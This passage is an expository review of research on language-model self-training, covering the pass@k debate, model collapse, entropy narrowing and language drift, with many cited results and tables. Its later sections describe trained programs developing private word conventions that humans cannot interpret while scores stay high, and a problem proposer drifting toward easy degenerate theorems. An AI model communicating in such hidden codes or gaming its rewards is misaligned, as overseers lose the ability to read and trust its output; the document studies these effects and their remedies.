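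Finding a model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case when responses are long, so no known method is always fast. But computing the probability of a response already written is easy. The base model's probabilities therefore determine an answer that the model seldom produces, and self-training can make the model produce it more often without adding any information.

How much sampling this takes depends on the coverage coefficient,

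C_cov = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x).

In the two-token example, C_cov is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, C_cov is a million, and the model needs about a million tries on average to produce that response once. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to C_cov. If good answers start with almost no probability, sampling will practically never find them, and the model will have no good answers to train on.

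They also prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage when the family of possible models has a simple enough structure. Their worked case is a linear model, which is much simpler than a real language model.

Good coverage helps only if the most probable response is also a good one. Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the most probable. This beat taking a single random response for every model on every task, but it did not always beat choosing the most likely token at each step. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5 did worse as the number of samples grew, because short responses have higher probabilities and the selected ones left out the reasoning. Voting on the final answer generally improved results more.

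Fine-tuning on the most probable responses preserved some of the improvement. The accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small model, rose by 19% in relative terms on MATH but by only 2% on grade-school problems, compared with choosing the most probable token at each step. These figures come from the best saved copy of the model in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

### The pass@k dispute

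Reinforcement learning with an exact checker does bring in outside information, so it could in principle go beyond sharpening. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that in practice it mostly doesn't. Their measure was pass@k, another name for coverage with k samples. For one problem with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

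Across mathematics, coding and questions about images, the trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version with 128 tries. In one run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. A model distilled from a stronger teacher, by contrast, stayed well above its base model at every number of tries.

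Lucky guesses could have produced these curves, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable grade-school problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. It also gave the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability, though the researchers checked this on only two competition problems.

By contrast, ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, argued that reinforcement learning can produce solutions the base model doesn't reach if training is longer and the tasks are more varied. The choice of test also matters. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) points out that many open base models, given 1,024 tries, already solve nearly every problem on common mathematics tests, so there is almost no room for training to raise pass@k, whatever the model has learned.

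Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew what each model had seen. The first stage of training covered problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. An answer counted only if every step was right. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer ones, it raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points, provided that the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the model's reach. The models also learned to solve problems in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, if 1% of the earlier training data had used it, but not if only 0.1% had.

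### Gains hidden by losses

A model can gain new abilities even as its pass@k falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable.

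Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing of the model's answers to training on problems it can already solve. If one of eight attempts is right, the success rate is probably around 1/8, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of answers. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Unlike DeepSeek's method, theirs can learn from a group of only wrong answers, because it gives each one a fixed penalty that pushes the model toward answers it hasn't tried. They then designed a method that weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k.

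| Test | Training | 1 try | 8 tries | 32 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | None | 64.5% | 88.2% | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 77.5% | 86.6% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| | Weighted by possible gain | 75.6% | 89.4% | 93.4% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | None | 7.4% | 20.9% | 31.8% | 53.3% |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 22.6% | 30.9% | 46.7% |
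| | Weighted by possible gain | 9.9% | 26.2% | 38.5% | 63.3% |

The weighted method gives up a little single-try accuracy but avoids the crossing. Its ten-point lead over the base model on AIME is three problems out of 30, which is weak evidence by itself. Preserving pass@k matters in a repeated loop because the next round of amplification will draw many samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that extra computation at answer time is most useful on borderline problems, and that ordinary training can eliminate those problems.

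Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that the trade-off is unavoidable under certain assumptions. Suppose that strategy A solves 60% of problems, strategy B solves the other 40%, and the model picks between them with equal probability on each try. It scores 50% with one try (pass@1) and 99.9% with ten. If training makes it choose A 90% of the time, it scores 58% with one try but only 86% with ten. Liu shows that whenever each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must make some problem less likely to be solved.

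The proof assumes that the strategies are fixed and that the model uses the same mix on every problem. Real models can do better by choosing a strategy to suit each problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forward from the start or backward from the result. Each method suits one type of puzzle. Reinforcement learning taught the model to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy on harder puzzles rose to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge, which fits the sharpening view, but the model became far more capable by learning when to use each method it already knew.

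### Long tasks

When a task has many steps, it is hard to tell whether a model has gained a new ability or become more likely to produce an answer it could already give. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points to how errors compound from step to step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time can already do the individual steps well, but the whole task is out of reach if it has 200 steps, because the model would complete it only about once in 1.4 billion tries. At 98% per step, it succeeds 1.8% of the time and has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

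This probably explains why some of the clearest gains come from agents, which are models that act over several turns and see the result of each action. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of tries grew, although their individual actions were no better on average. From the same starting point, the trained agent chose the better action in only 47% of coding situations and 43% of positions in a simple grid game. After a planted mistake, it chose the better action about two thirds of the time in both settings. When the agents had few turns, the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed because they had less time to recover.

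Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained agent's successful runs. Each action was fairly typical of the base model, but the trained agent was about e²²⁸, or 10⁹⁹, times as likely to produce the complete runs. This ratio exaggerates the difference in ability because it depends on the exact wording of the runs, and the base model might do the same job in other words.

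Two further results from November 2026 point in opposite directions. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of 300 problems within 256 tries, against 85.7% for the model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that on mathematics the trained model fell behind its starting model when both were given many tries, as in earlier studies, with pass@64 falling from 66.7% to 63.3%. But that test had 30 problems, so the drop is one problem. The *AuXSpec* result is much stronger evidence, though the gap was still narrowing at 256 tries and might have narrowed further with more.

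More informative rewards can also help when the base model almost never succeeds. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that produced a desired sequence about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success failed to teach the model the sequence, while rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. Partial credit provides more outside information per attempt, but it requires someone to know what counts as progress.

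Yue and colleagues were right about the standard recipe on familiar mathematics and coding tests, where later studies keep finding the same crossing. But their conclusion no longer holds as a general limit on reinforcement learning. They had suggested that longer training and interaction over several turns might change the result.

### A gain with no checker

A model can also find new uses for old data without anyone marking its answers. Ordinary training treats each document separately, so it makes little use of the connections between, say, a research paper and the code that implements it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, turn those connections into training text:

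1. Software finds pairs of similar documents in the training collection.
2. The model, already trained on the collection, learns to write one document of a pair when given the other.
3. The model receives documents from the collection and writes a large number of new, related ones.
4. A fresh model trains on the real and the synthetic documents together.

The largest experiment trained a three-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, combining synthetic text with a collection of only 50 billion tokens of real text. The comparison model was trained on that collection repeated 20 times, for the same total. The model trained partly on synthetic text did better, closing a significant part of the gap between the comparison model and one that had access to 20 times as much real text.

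No teacher or checker was involved. The result is still consistent with the data processing inequality, because the connections were already in the collection. It is also consistent with the calculation showing that a model learns nothing, on average, from its own unaltered samples, because training on pairs had changed what the model writes. The new documents presented the ideas of the originals in other forms instead of merely paraphrasing them. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes a related way to expand a small specialist collection so that a model can absorb it.

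### Silver's bet and Sutton's objection

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, is betting that learning by trial and error will take AI far beyond games. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The funding shows investors' confidence in Silver, but it isn't evidence that the method will work.

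Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also wants machines to learn from experience, and in 2025 he wrote an essay with Silver predicting an "era of experience". But in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant correction from outside.

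This objection does not apply to Go, because the simulator reproduces the whole game. It is strongest where the simulator omits most of what matters, such as how a patient will respond to a new drug. However much data a model generated from what it had already learned about the drug, a trial would still be necessary. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining partly supports Sutton even for ordinary text, since the model trained on more real documents still performed better with the same amount of computation. But it also shows that synthetic data can be very useful when no more real text is available.

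## Repeated rounds: plateaus, loss of variety and collapse

In a forum discussion, Gwern argued that self-training brings real gains for two or three rounds and then stalls or makes the model worse, partly because a model that has learned to write only its better answers can no longer distinguish the best among them. On this view there can be no "ChatGPT-Zero", a chatbot that bootstraps itself as AlphaGo Zero did. Gwern thought self-training mainly lacked active selection of new data, which happens automatically in a game whenever the search tries another move.

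### How many rounds help

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested a method called ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models. The models wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training problems. The researchers kept up to ten correct solutions per problem, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process. The largest model scored 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop added only 1.6 points over doing all the sampling at once. On programming problems, scores fell in the second round. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting, especially in programming, where it had only 2,342 training problems.

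DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept improving for much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that group-based training raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. Training used each batch of 8,192 answers for 16 updates, so the model generated new answers about 650 times.

Those rounds are much smaller than ReST-EM's, which each used 240,000 solutions. The DeepSeek run produced about as many answers as 22 rounds of ReST-EM. It went through its question set only 1.6 times, which left less room for overfitting. Repetition doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the score jumped at update 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length.

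The "Zero" in R1-Zero means it learned to reason without human-written examples of reasoning. But it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on human text, so it isn't a ChatGPT-Zero either. The networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained from random weights are closer to Gwern's idea but fall far short of a chatbot.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports gains over "many thousands of steps" of reinforcement learning, again from a base model pretrained on human data (30 trillion tokens). The gains were log-linear, meaning that each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. Such a curve never goes flat, but each point takes more training than the last. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds five points, the next five take another 2,000 steps and the five after that another 4,000.

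Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play in Lean for 200 rounds, far longer than earlier work of this kind. A model with seven billion parameters tried to prove 3,323 theorems, with eight attempts at each per round. For every theorem still unsolved, a proposer (another copy of the model) wrote a simpler related problem for practice. A third copy, the guide, scored how relevant and how clearly stated each new problem was. To estimate where the process would end, Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

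R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the number of proofs attempted and R(C) is the share of theorems solved at least once. R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the number of attempts at which the model is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The fitted ceiling was 67.1%, about 7% higher than for reinforcement learning on the theorems alone. Self-play passed the reinforcement learning ceiling within 80 rounds. By the end, the small model had solved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model solves in four tries. R(C) can't fall, since a theorem stays counted once the model has proved it, but the share solved within eight fresh attempts also rose steadily. The loop therefore kept working for 200 rounds, although the fit implies that about a third of the theorems would remain unsolved however long it ran.

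Some runs that seem to have plateaued may still be able to improve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that had apparently levelled off at 30.0% accuracy. It reached 40.8% after it was restarted with a constant learning rate and trained for 2,000 more steps.

Two or three rounds is therefore not a general limit when something outside the model checks the answers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes saturation as the consensus, but its evidence concerns models that revise their own text or try to correct their own errors. Those setups are closer to the closed loop on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the later rounds added little. Gwern's estimate has been fairly accurate for loops of that kind.

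### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A model on a plateau stays as good as it was, while a model that collapses gets worse. The simplest example of collapse needs no language model. Suppose heights in a population follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is then 100. Each round goes as follows:

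1. Draw ten heights at random from the current curve.
2. Calculate their mean and variance.
3. Replace the old curve with one that has this mean and variance, and throw everything else away.

The first draw might be 154, 161, 164, 168, 170, 172, 174, 177, 182 and 188. Their mean is 171, and their average squared distance from 171 is 90.4, so the next ten heights come from a slightly narrower curve. Their average squared distance from the true mean of 170 is 91.4. The average squared distance is always smallest when measured from the sample's own mean, so it tends to understate the real spread.

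This way of fitting is called maximum likelihood, because it chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. Ordinary language-model training does the same with text. For a bell curve and n samples, it multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/n on average. With ten samples, the expected variance shrinks by a tenth per round, and after 20 rounds the share left is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

Most runs keep less variance than the average, because a few that happen to stay wide pull it up. The median run keeps only about 1% of its original variance. Dividing by nine instead of ten in step 2 corrects the average, but the median run still ends at about 10%. The centre also drifts, and after 20 rounds it is typically about 9 cm from 170 cm. The final curve produces nearly identical heights, probably around the wrong value.

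Larger samples slow this down a lot. With 1,000 heights per round, the expected variance takes about 700 rounds to halve. But text contains many rare things, which can disappear quickly. If one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model that learned only from that sample could not recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem wide attention with a 2024 paper in *Nature* on models trained on recursively generated data. As Yang and colleagues summarize it, each generation learns from the previous one's output and gradually forgets the original distribution, including its diversity. Herel trained GPT-2 at length on its own output until it wrote repetitive text (*Collapse of Self-trained Language Models*, 2024).

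This is consistent with the earlier calculation that training on unaltered samples doesn't change a model on average. Each finite sample still shifts the model slightly in a random direction, and these errors add up if nothing corrects them.

### Keeping the original data

The bell curve collapses because step 3 throws the old heights away. Suppose instead that each round keeps all the earlier heights, including the original ten, adds ten new ones, and fits the next curve to all of them.

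| Rounds | Variance left, only the latest ten heights | Variance left, all heights kept | Typical error of the centre, latest ten | Typical error of the centre, all kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 3.2 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 5 | 59% | 86% | 6.4 cm | 3.8 cm |
| 10 | 35% | 85% | 8.1 cm | 3.9 cm |
| 20 | 12% | 85% | 9.4 cm | 3.9 cm |

In round t, the new heights make up 1/t of the pool, so a random error in them moves the mean by 1/t as much. Its contribution to the squared error is multiplied by 1/t², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. The expected variance therefore never falls below 84% of the original, however long the process runs.

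In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed accumulating real and synthetic data together as a remedy for collapse. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* goes further and argues that the collapse results don't apply to real training, because no developer discards all real data and trains only on random model output.

Keeping the data prevents most of the damage, but it doesn't improve anything. The centre in the last column is never more accurate than after the first round. A loop also needs selection or new information to improve.

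### How much selection is enough

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, asked how little outside help a model needs to keep improving. In their procedure, the model tries every training problem several times, and an exact checker keeps the correct answers. The problems it fails go to an outside source, which has to get only a small share β of them right, and nobody needs to know which of its answers are correct. The next model trains on both sets of answers and on everything from earlier rounds.

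They prove that this leads to a model that answers nearly every training problem correctly for any nonzero β. The number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/β. If 95% of the outside answers are wrong, the theorem guarantees 99% accuracy on 7,000 problems, with high probability, after 147 rounds of about 380 tries per problem.

Wrong outside answers do little lasting damage. Once a correct answer enters the training set, the model gives it in at least one of its many tries. The checker accepts it, and from then on it enters the set every round with full weight. The wrong answers stay in the set, but their total weight remains small.

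The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the model reproduces its training data perfectly, the checker never errs, and the source keeps solving a share β of the remaining problems even when only the hardest are left. Amin and colleagues defend the last assumption on the grounds that people could build on the improving model's nearly correct attempts. The theorem also does not cover new problems, so they ran an experiment with a two-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The outside source was another small model with a fixed number of tries, and they used the answer key to pick out its correct answers.

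| Training | Rounds | Test accuracy | Training problems solved within 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.9% | 62.6% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 1 | 36.9% | 74.4% |
| All of its own answers | 5 | 15.3% | 39.3% |
| Only its correct answers | 5 | 37.1% | 72.8% |
| Correct answers, plus outside answers to random problems | 5 | 42.0% | 78.3% |
| Correct answers, plus outside answers to failed problems | 5 | 44.6% | 84.3% |

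Without selection, the model lost almost a third of its accuracy in five rounds. A simple filter turned the loss into a large gain. Outside answers raised accuracy further, and about a third of that extra gain came from using them on the problems the model had failed. When half of the outside answers were wrong, the model still scored 43.8%. On programming, with only 374 training problems, filtering alone did about as well on the test as the full method.

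### The argument that collapse is inevitable

Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) reports on a paper by Hector Zenil and concludes that language models need constant training on external, human-generated data to avoid collapse. The paper, now titled *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), makes a more conditional argument.

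In each round, a share α of the training data is fresh data from the real world, and the rest comes from the latest model. Training adds a random error. For any average property of the data, such as the mean height, this gives

new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + α × true mean + error.

The middle term pulls the model back toward reality. If α stays at 10%, the expected squared error settles at about 5.3 times that of a single round. If α is zero, the error passes that level in the sixth round and keeps growing. The main theorem concerns a loop in which α shrinks toward zero, meant to represent an AI system that improves itself with less and less outside help. Combining several models doesn't avoid the problem, because they would still learn from one another's output.

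The mathematics is sound for the loop it describes, but a shrinking share of human data doesn't cause collapse by itself. In the growing pool of heights, the original ten make up only 5% of the data after 20 rounds and less after that, yet the curve barely changes. The theorem also requires that the synthetic data come only from the latest model and that the errors stay the same size.

Few real training loops meet all these conditions. Herel's GPT-2 and the unfiltered run by Amin and colleagues come close, and both deteriorated. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof don't come close, and the paper exempts cases where a formal, executable environment determines what is true. STaR, ReST-EM and R1-Zero checked answers against outside information in every round. STaR and ReST-EM also fine-tuned the original model afresh each time.

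The hard case is a closed loop, where the paper argues that a learned judge is subject to the same collapse as the model it judges. R-Zero gives this some support, since its majority answers became less accurate over three rounds. But its solver kept improving meanwhile, and three rounds are too few to show what would eventually happen.

So outside input seems necessary for lasting improvement, as Amin and colleagues also conclude. It doesn't have to be human-written text, as Hackaday suggests, because a proof checker or a set of tests can supply it. Collapse also doesn't happen to a finished model. As a reader commented under the article, a developer can delete the result of a failed training run and restore the earlier version.

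### How selection narrows the answers

A good filter prevents collapse from accumulated errors, but selection can itself reduce variety. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time. After perfect filtering and retraining, it would use A 75% of the time and B 25%, still a ratio of three to one.

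Reinforcement learning doesn't preserve the ratio. In its simplest form, the average update to each option's raw score is

probability of the option × (its reward − average reward).

The average reward here is 0.4, so A's score rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A gains more because the model samples it more often, and this gain makes A even more common in the next round. If training continues in small steps until the model is right 95% of the time, A will be about 11 times as likely as B.

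Researchers usually track this narrowing with entropy, which for each token is −Σ p log p. It is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. In a run described in *What Broke & Why*, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every choice were between two tokens, their probabilities would have gone from roughly 95:5 to 99:1.

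Lower entropy isn't always bad. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that it may reflect fewer errors, fewer ways of wording the same solution, or the loss of whole solution strategies. The paper proposes grouping correct answers by strategy, and reserves the term "harmful collapse" for cases where the model loses strategies and also either solves fewer problems when given many tries or does worse on unfamiliar problems.

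Bailey and colleagues showed how the narrowing can deprive a loop of training signal. When they trained the solver with a group-based method like DeepSeek's, its entropy fell rapidly, and it came to solve most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward for problems at either extreme, so it stopped learning. The system then had essentially the same ceiling as the solver trained without a proposer.

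### Keeping alternatives available

Bailey and colleagues fixed this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved in at most half of its attempts. Entropy then stayed stable, and the proposer kept learning to write problems of varied difficulty. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they gave more weight to problems where training could still raise pass@k.

Plain filtering doesn't always cause narrowing either. After ReST-EM, PaLM 2 was more likely to solve a problem at every number of tries Singh and colleagues tested. With a majority vote over 64 answers, its score on MATH rose from 44.0% to 48.8%. The limit of ten solutions per problem kept easy problems from dominating the training set. Restarting from the original model in each round, rather than continuing from the latest version, also improved results on a programming test the model hadn't trained for.

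Many other methods change the training rule. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) lists rewards for higher entropy, looser limits on how much a single update may change a token's probability, and a better balance of right and wrong samples. Another common method penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used this penalty in the long runs in *ProRL*. DeepSeek used a weak version and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could keep changing. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) also lists methods that reward pass@k directly, and training that alternates between reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning.

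A fixed reward for entropy is probably too crude. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that such a reward doesn't reliably prevent collapse, and describes an alternative that gives a bonus for final answers the model has rarely produced. This encourages different solutions rather than random wording.

The proposer's problems need variety too. Without the guide, Bailey and colleagues' proposer learned to write theorems whose conclusions were long chains of statements joined by "or". Such theorems eventually made up more than 80% of its problems, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver could prove more of these problems but learned less from them, and the fitted ceiling fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. That difference is small relative to the fit's own variation,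 which can be 1.1 points.

Showing the proposer the unsolved theorems mattered much more. Without them or the guide, it still produced plenty of difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. This supports Gwern's view that self-training usually lacks selection of new data. Freezing the proposer prevented the strange theorems, but the solver soon mastered all the problems the proposer generated.

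The guide relied partly on outside input. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after reading the generated problems and noting their flaws, and fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini. The guide stayed fixed throughout the run, but they expect the hardest theorems to need one that learns too, because the kind of practice problem that helps will change as the solver improves.

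## How meaning drifts while scores rise

Two programs play a simple game. The first sees a ball on the left or right of a screen and sends one word to the second, which can't see the ball and has to point to it. At first both programs use "left" and "right" as people do, but later they swap the two words. When the ball is on the left, the first program sends "right" and the second points left. They win every round this way, but a person who took the place of either program would lose every round.

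Collapse makes a model's output less varied and less accurate, so ordinary tests can reveal it. When meaning drifts, however, the output can stay fluent and the score perfect even though the model's words or judgements no longer match human use.

A little algebra shows why the score can't reveal the swap. Suppose the first program uses the words as people do with probability a, and the second interprets them as people do with probability b. They win when both follow human use or both reverse it, so

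win rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The win rate is 100% when a and b are both 1, and also when both are 0. If both are 0.9, the win rate is 82%, and the pair raises it by moving toward human use. If both are 0.4, the win rate is 52%, and the pair raises it by moving toward the swap. Training for the score makes the programs agree with each other, but whether people would agree with them too depends on where the programs started. An outright swap is fairly unlikely for words a model knows well and more likely for words it has barely learned.

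### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift:

- In structural drift, the text stops being fluent or grammatical. One of their models wrote "it is camping camping".
- In semantic drift, words lose their literal meaning. Another of their models used "tree" for the ground. The left-right swap is also semantic drift.
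- In pragmatic drift, a sentence may be fluent and true, but the model receiving it draws a conclusion from it that a person would not.

They studied all three in a game where a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. The speaker began as an image-captioning model. On the harder pairs of scenes, a listener program using its captions picked the right scene 77% of the time, and people did so 78% of the time. After the speaker and listener trained together to score well in the game, the listener was right 82% of the time and people only 62%.

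That speaker's messages had become ungrammatical, so a further experiment isolated pragmatic drift. The speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was true and in good English. When training changed only how the speaker chose, the listener scored 88% and people scored 92%. When training also changed how both programs processed images, the listener's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

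In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the listener picked the correct scene. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two programs had formed a private convention in which the message meant something more specific, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the scene had darker pixels. Checks of grammar or truth would not flag this message. The researchers measured pragmatic drift as the gap between the listener's score and the human score, so measuring it requires people to play the game.

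### The translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which drift is easy to measure. One program translates a French picture caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both had first learned from translated talks. They then trained together on captions, with the first program earning a reward of

R = log p(correct German | English message),

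where the second program supplies the probability. Nothing in this reward requires the message to be English. The researchers held back the correct English captions and used them only to measure drift. Their measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one.

| Training | BLEU for the English | BLEU for the final German |
|---|---|---|
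| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second program trains | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both train on the task reward | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task reward plus a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, plus a reward for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by eight points while the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the English began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The German still described an older man in black looking at the table.

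One trained model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where a person had written "child". No training text linked the two words, so the programs must have acquired the new meaning while training together. A word that the task hardly uses can change meaning this way without causing misunderstandings. Swapping "left" and "right" is harder because the programs would often misunderstand each other partway through the change.

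The reward for fluent English is the message's log probability under a separate language model. It repaired much of the grammar, but a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a message that should say "2 elephants and 1 lion". A fluency reward alone would accept "democracy is a political system". In practice, the reward also led the model to write far too many quotation marks, which are common in the separate language model's training text.

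The picture reward uses a separate model that matches captions to images. Calling a child a punk makes the right picture harder to find, so the reward falls. The researchers saw no such substitutions when they used both extra rewards. With a language model trained on captions, the English score recovered to 26.2, close to its starting value.

Both rewards also improved the German translations, so preventing drift didn't reduce performance here. Real English may have been a better channel because the second program had already learned to translate it. But the remedy needs a picture for every training sentence and a fixed matching model. It works for "child" and "jacket" but would be much harder to apply to words that are difficult to picture, such as "fair" or "soon".

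### Replaying human text

A more general remedy is to keep training on human examples during the task. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, call this family of methods supervised self-play (S2P). They reason that the intended language meets two conditions: it fits the human examples, and it earns a high score. Many private codes meet the second condition, but far fewer meet both. A common version trains on

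loss = task loss + α × loss on human text,

where α sets the weight of the human text.

Lowe and colleagues found it best to train on the human examples before self-play. When programs invented a code first, later human examples mostly corrected only the words they covered. Even with human examples first, more than one language could meet both conditions. Across 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, programs scored slightly better with their own partners than with partners from other runs. Distilling several of them into one model improved the results, probably because averaging removes conventions peculiar to one pair.

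In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) compared S2P with their own method, Seeded Iterated Learning (SIL), on the translation game. They also measured how often an image model could use the English message to pick the right picture out of 20.

| Training | BLEU for the English | BLEU for the German | Right picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
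| Task reward only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| S2P, α = 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| S2P, α = 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| S2P, α = 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| SIL | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

Raising α reduces the drift in the English but also lowers the German score. The middle setting seems to balance the two, at least at the point in each run where the German was best, which is where these scores were taken. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for longer, and the English of the S2P models suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. At the same point, the updates from the task and from the human text began to push the parameters in opposite directions. Raising α only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. The researchers suspect the cause was a mismatch between the human text, which came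 from talks, and the picture captions in the task.

### Seeded Iterated Learning

SIL uses human text only to train the starting model. Each round goes as follows:

1. Copy the current pair of programs. The copy is the teacher and the original is the student.
2. Train the teacher on the task for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher translate French captions into English.
4. Train the student's first program to imitate those translations for 200 steps.
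5. Train the student's second program for 300 steps to work with the new English, then discard the teacher.

The method relies on short imitation. In 200 steps, the student can learn patterns that recur across many captions but has little chance to memorise the teacher's oddities. After most rounds, a separate language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's. Consistent with this explanation, longer imitation made the language worse in a simpler game when the student matched the teacher's full probabilities instead of its chosen words.

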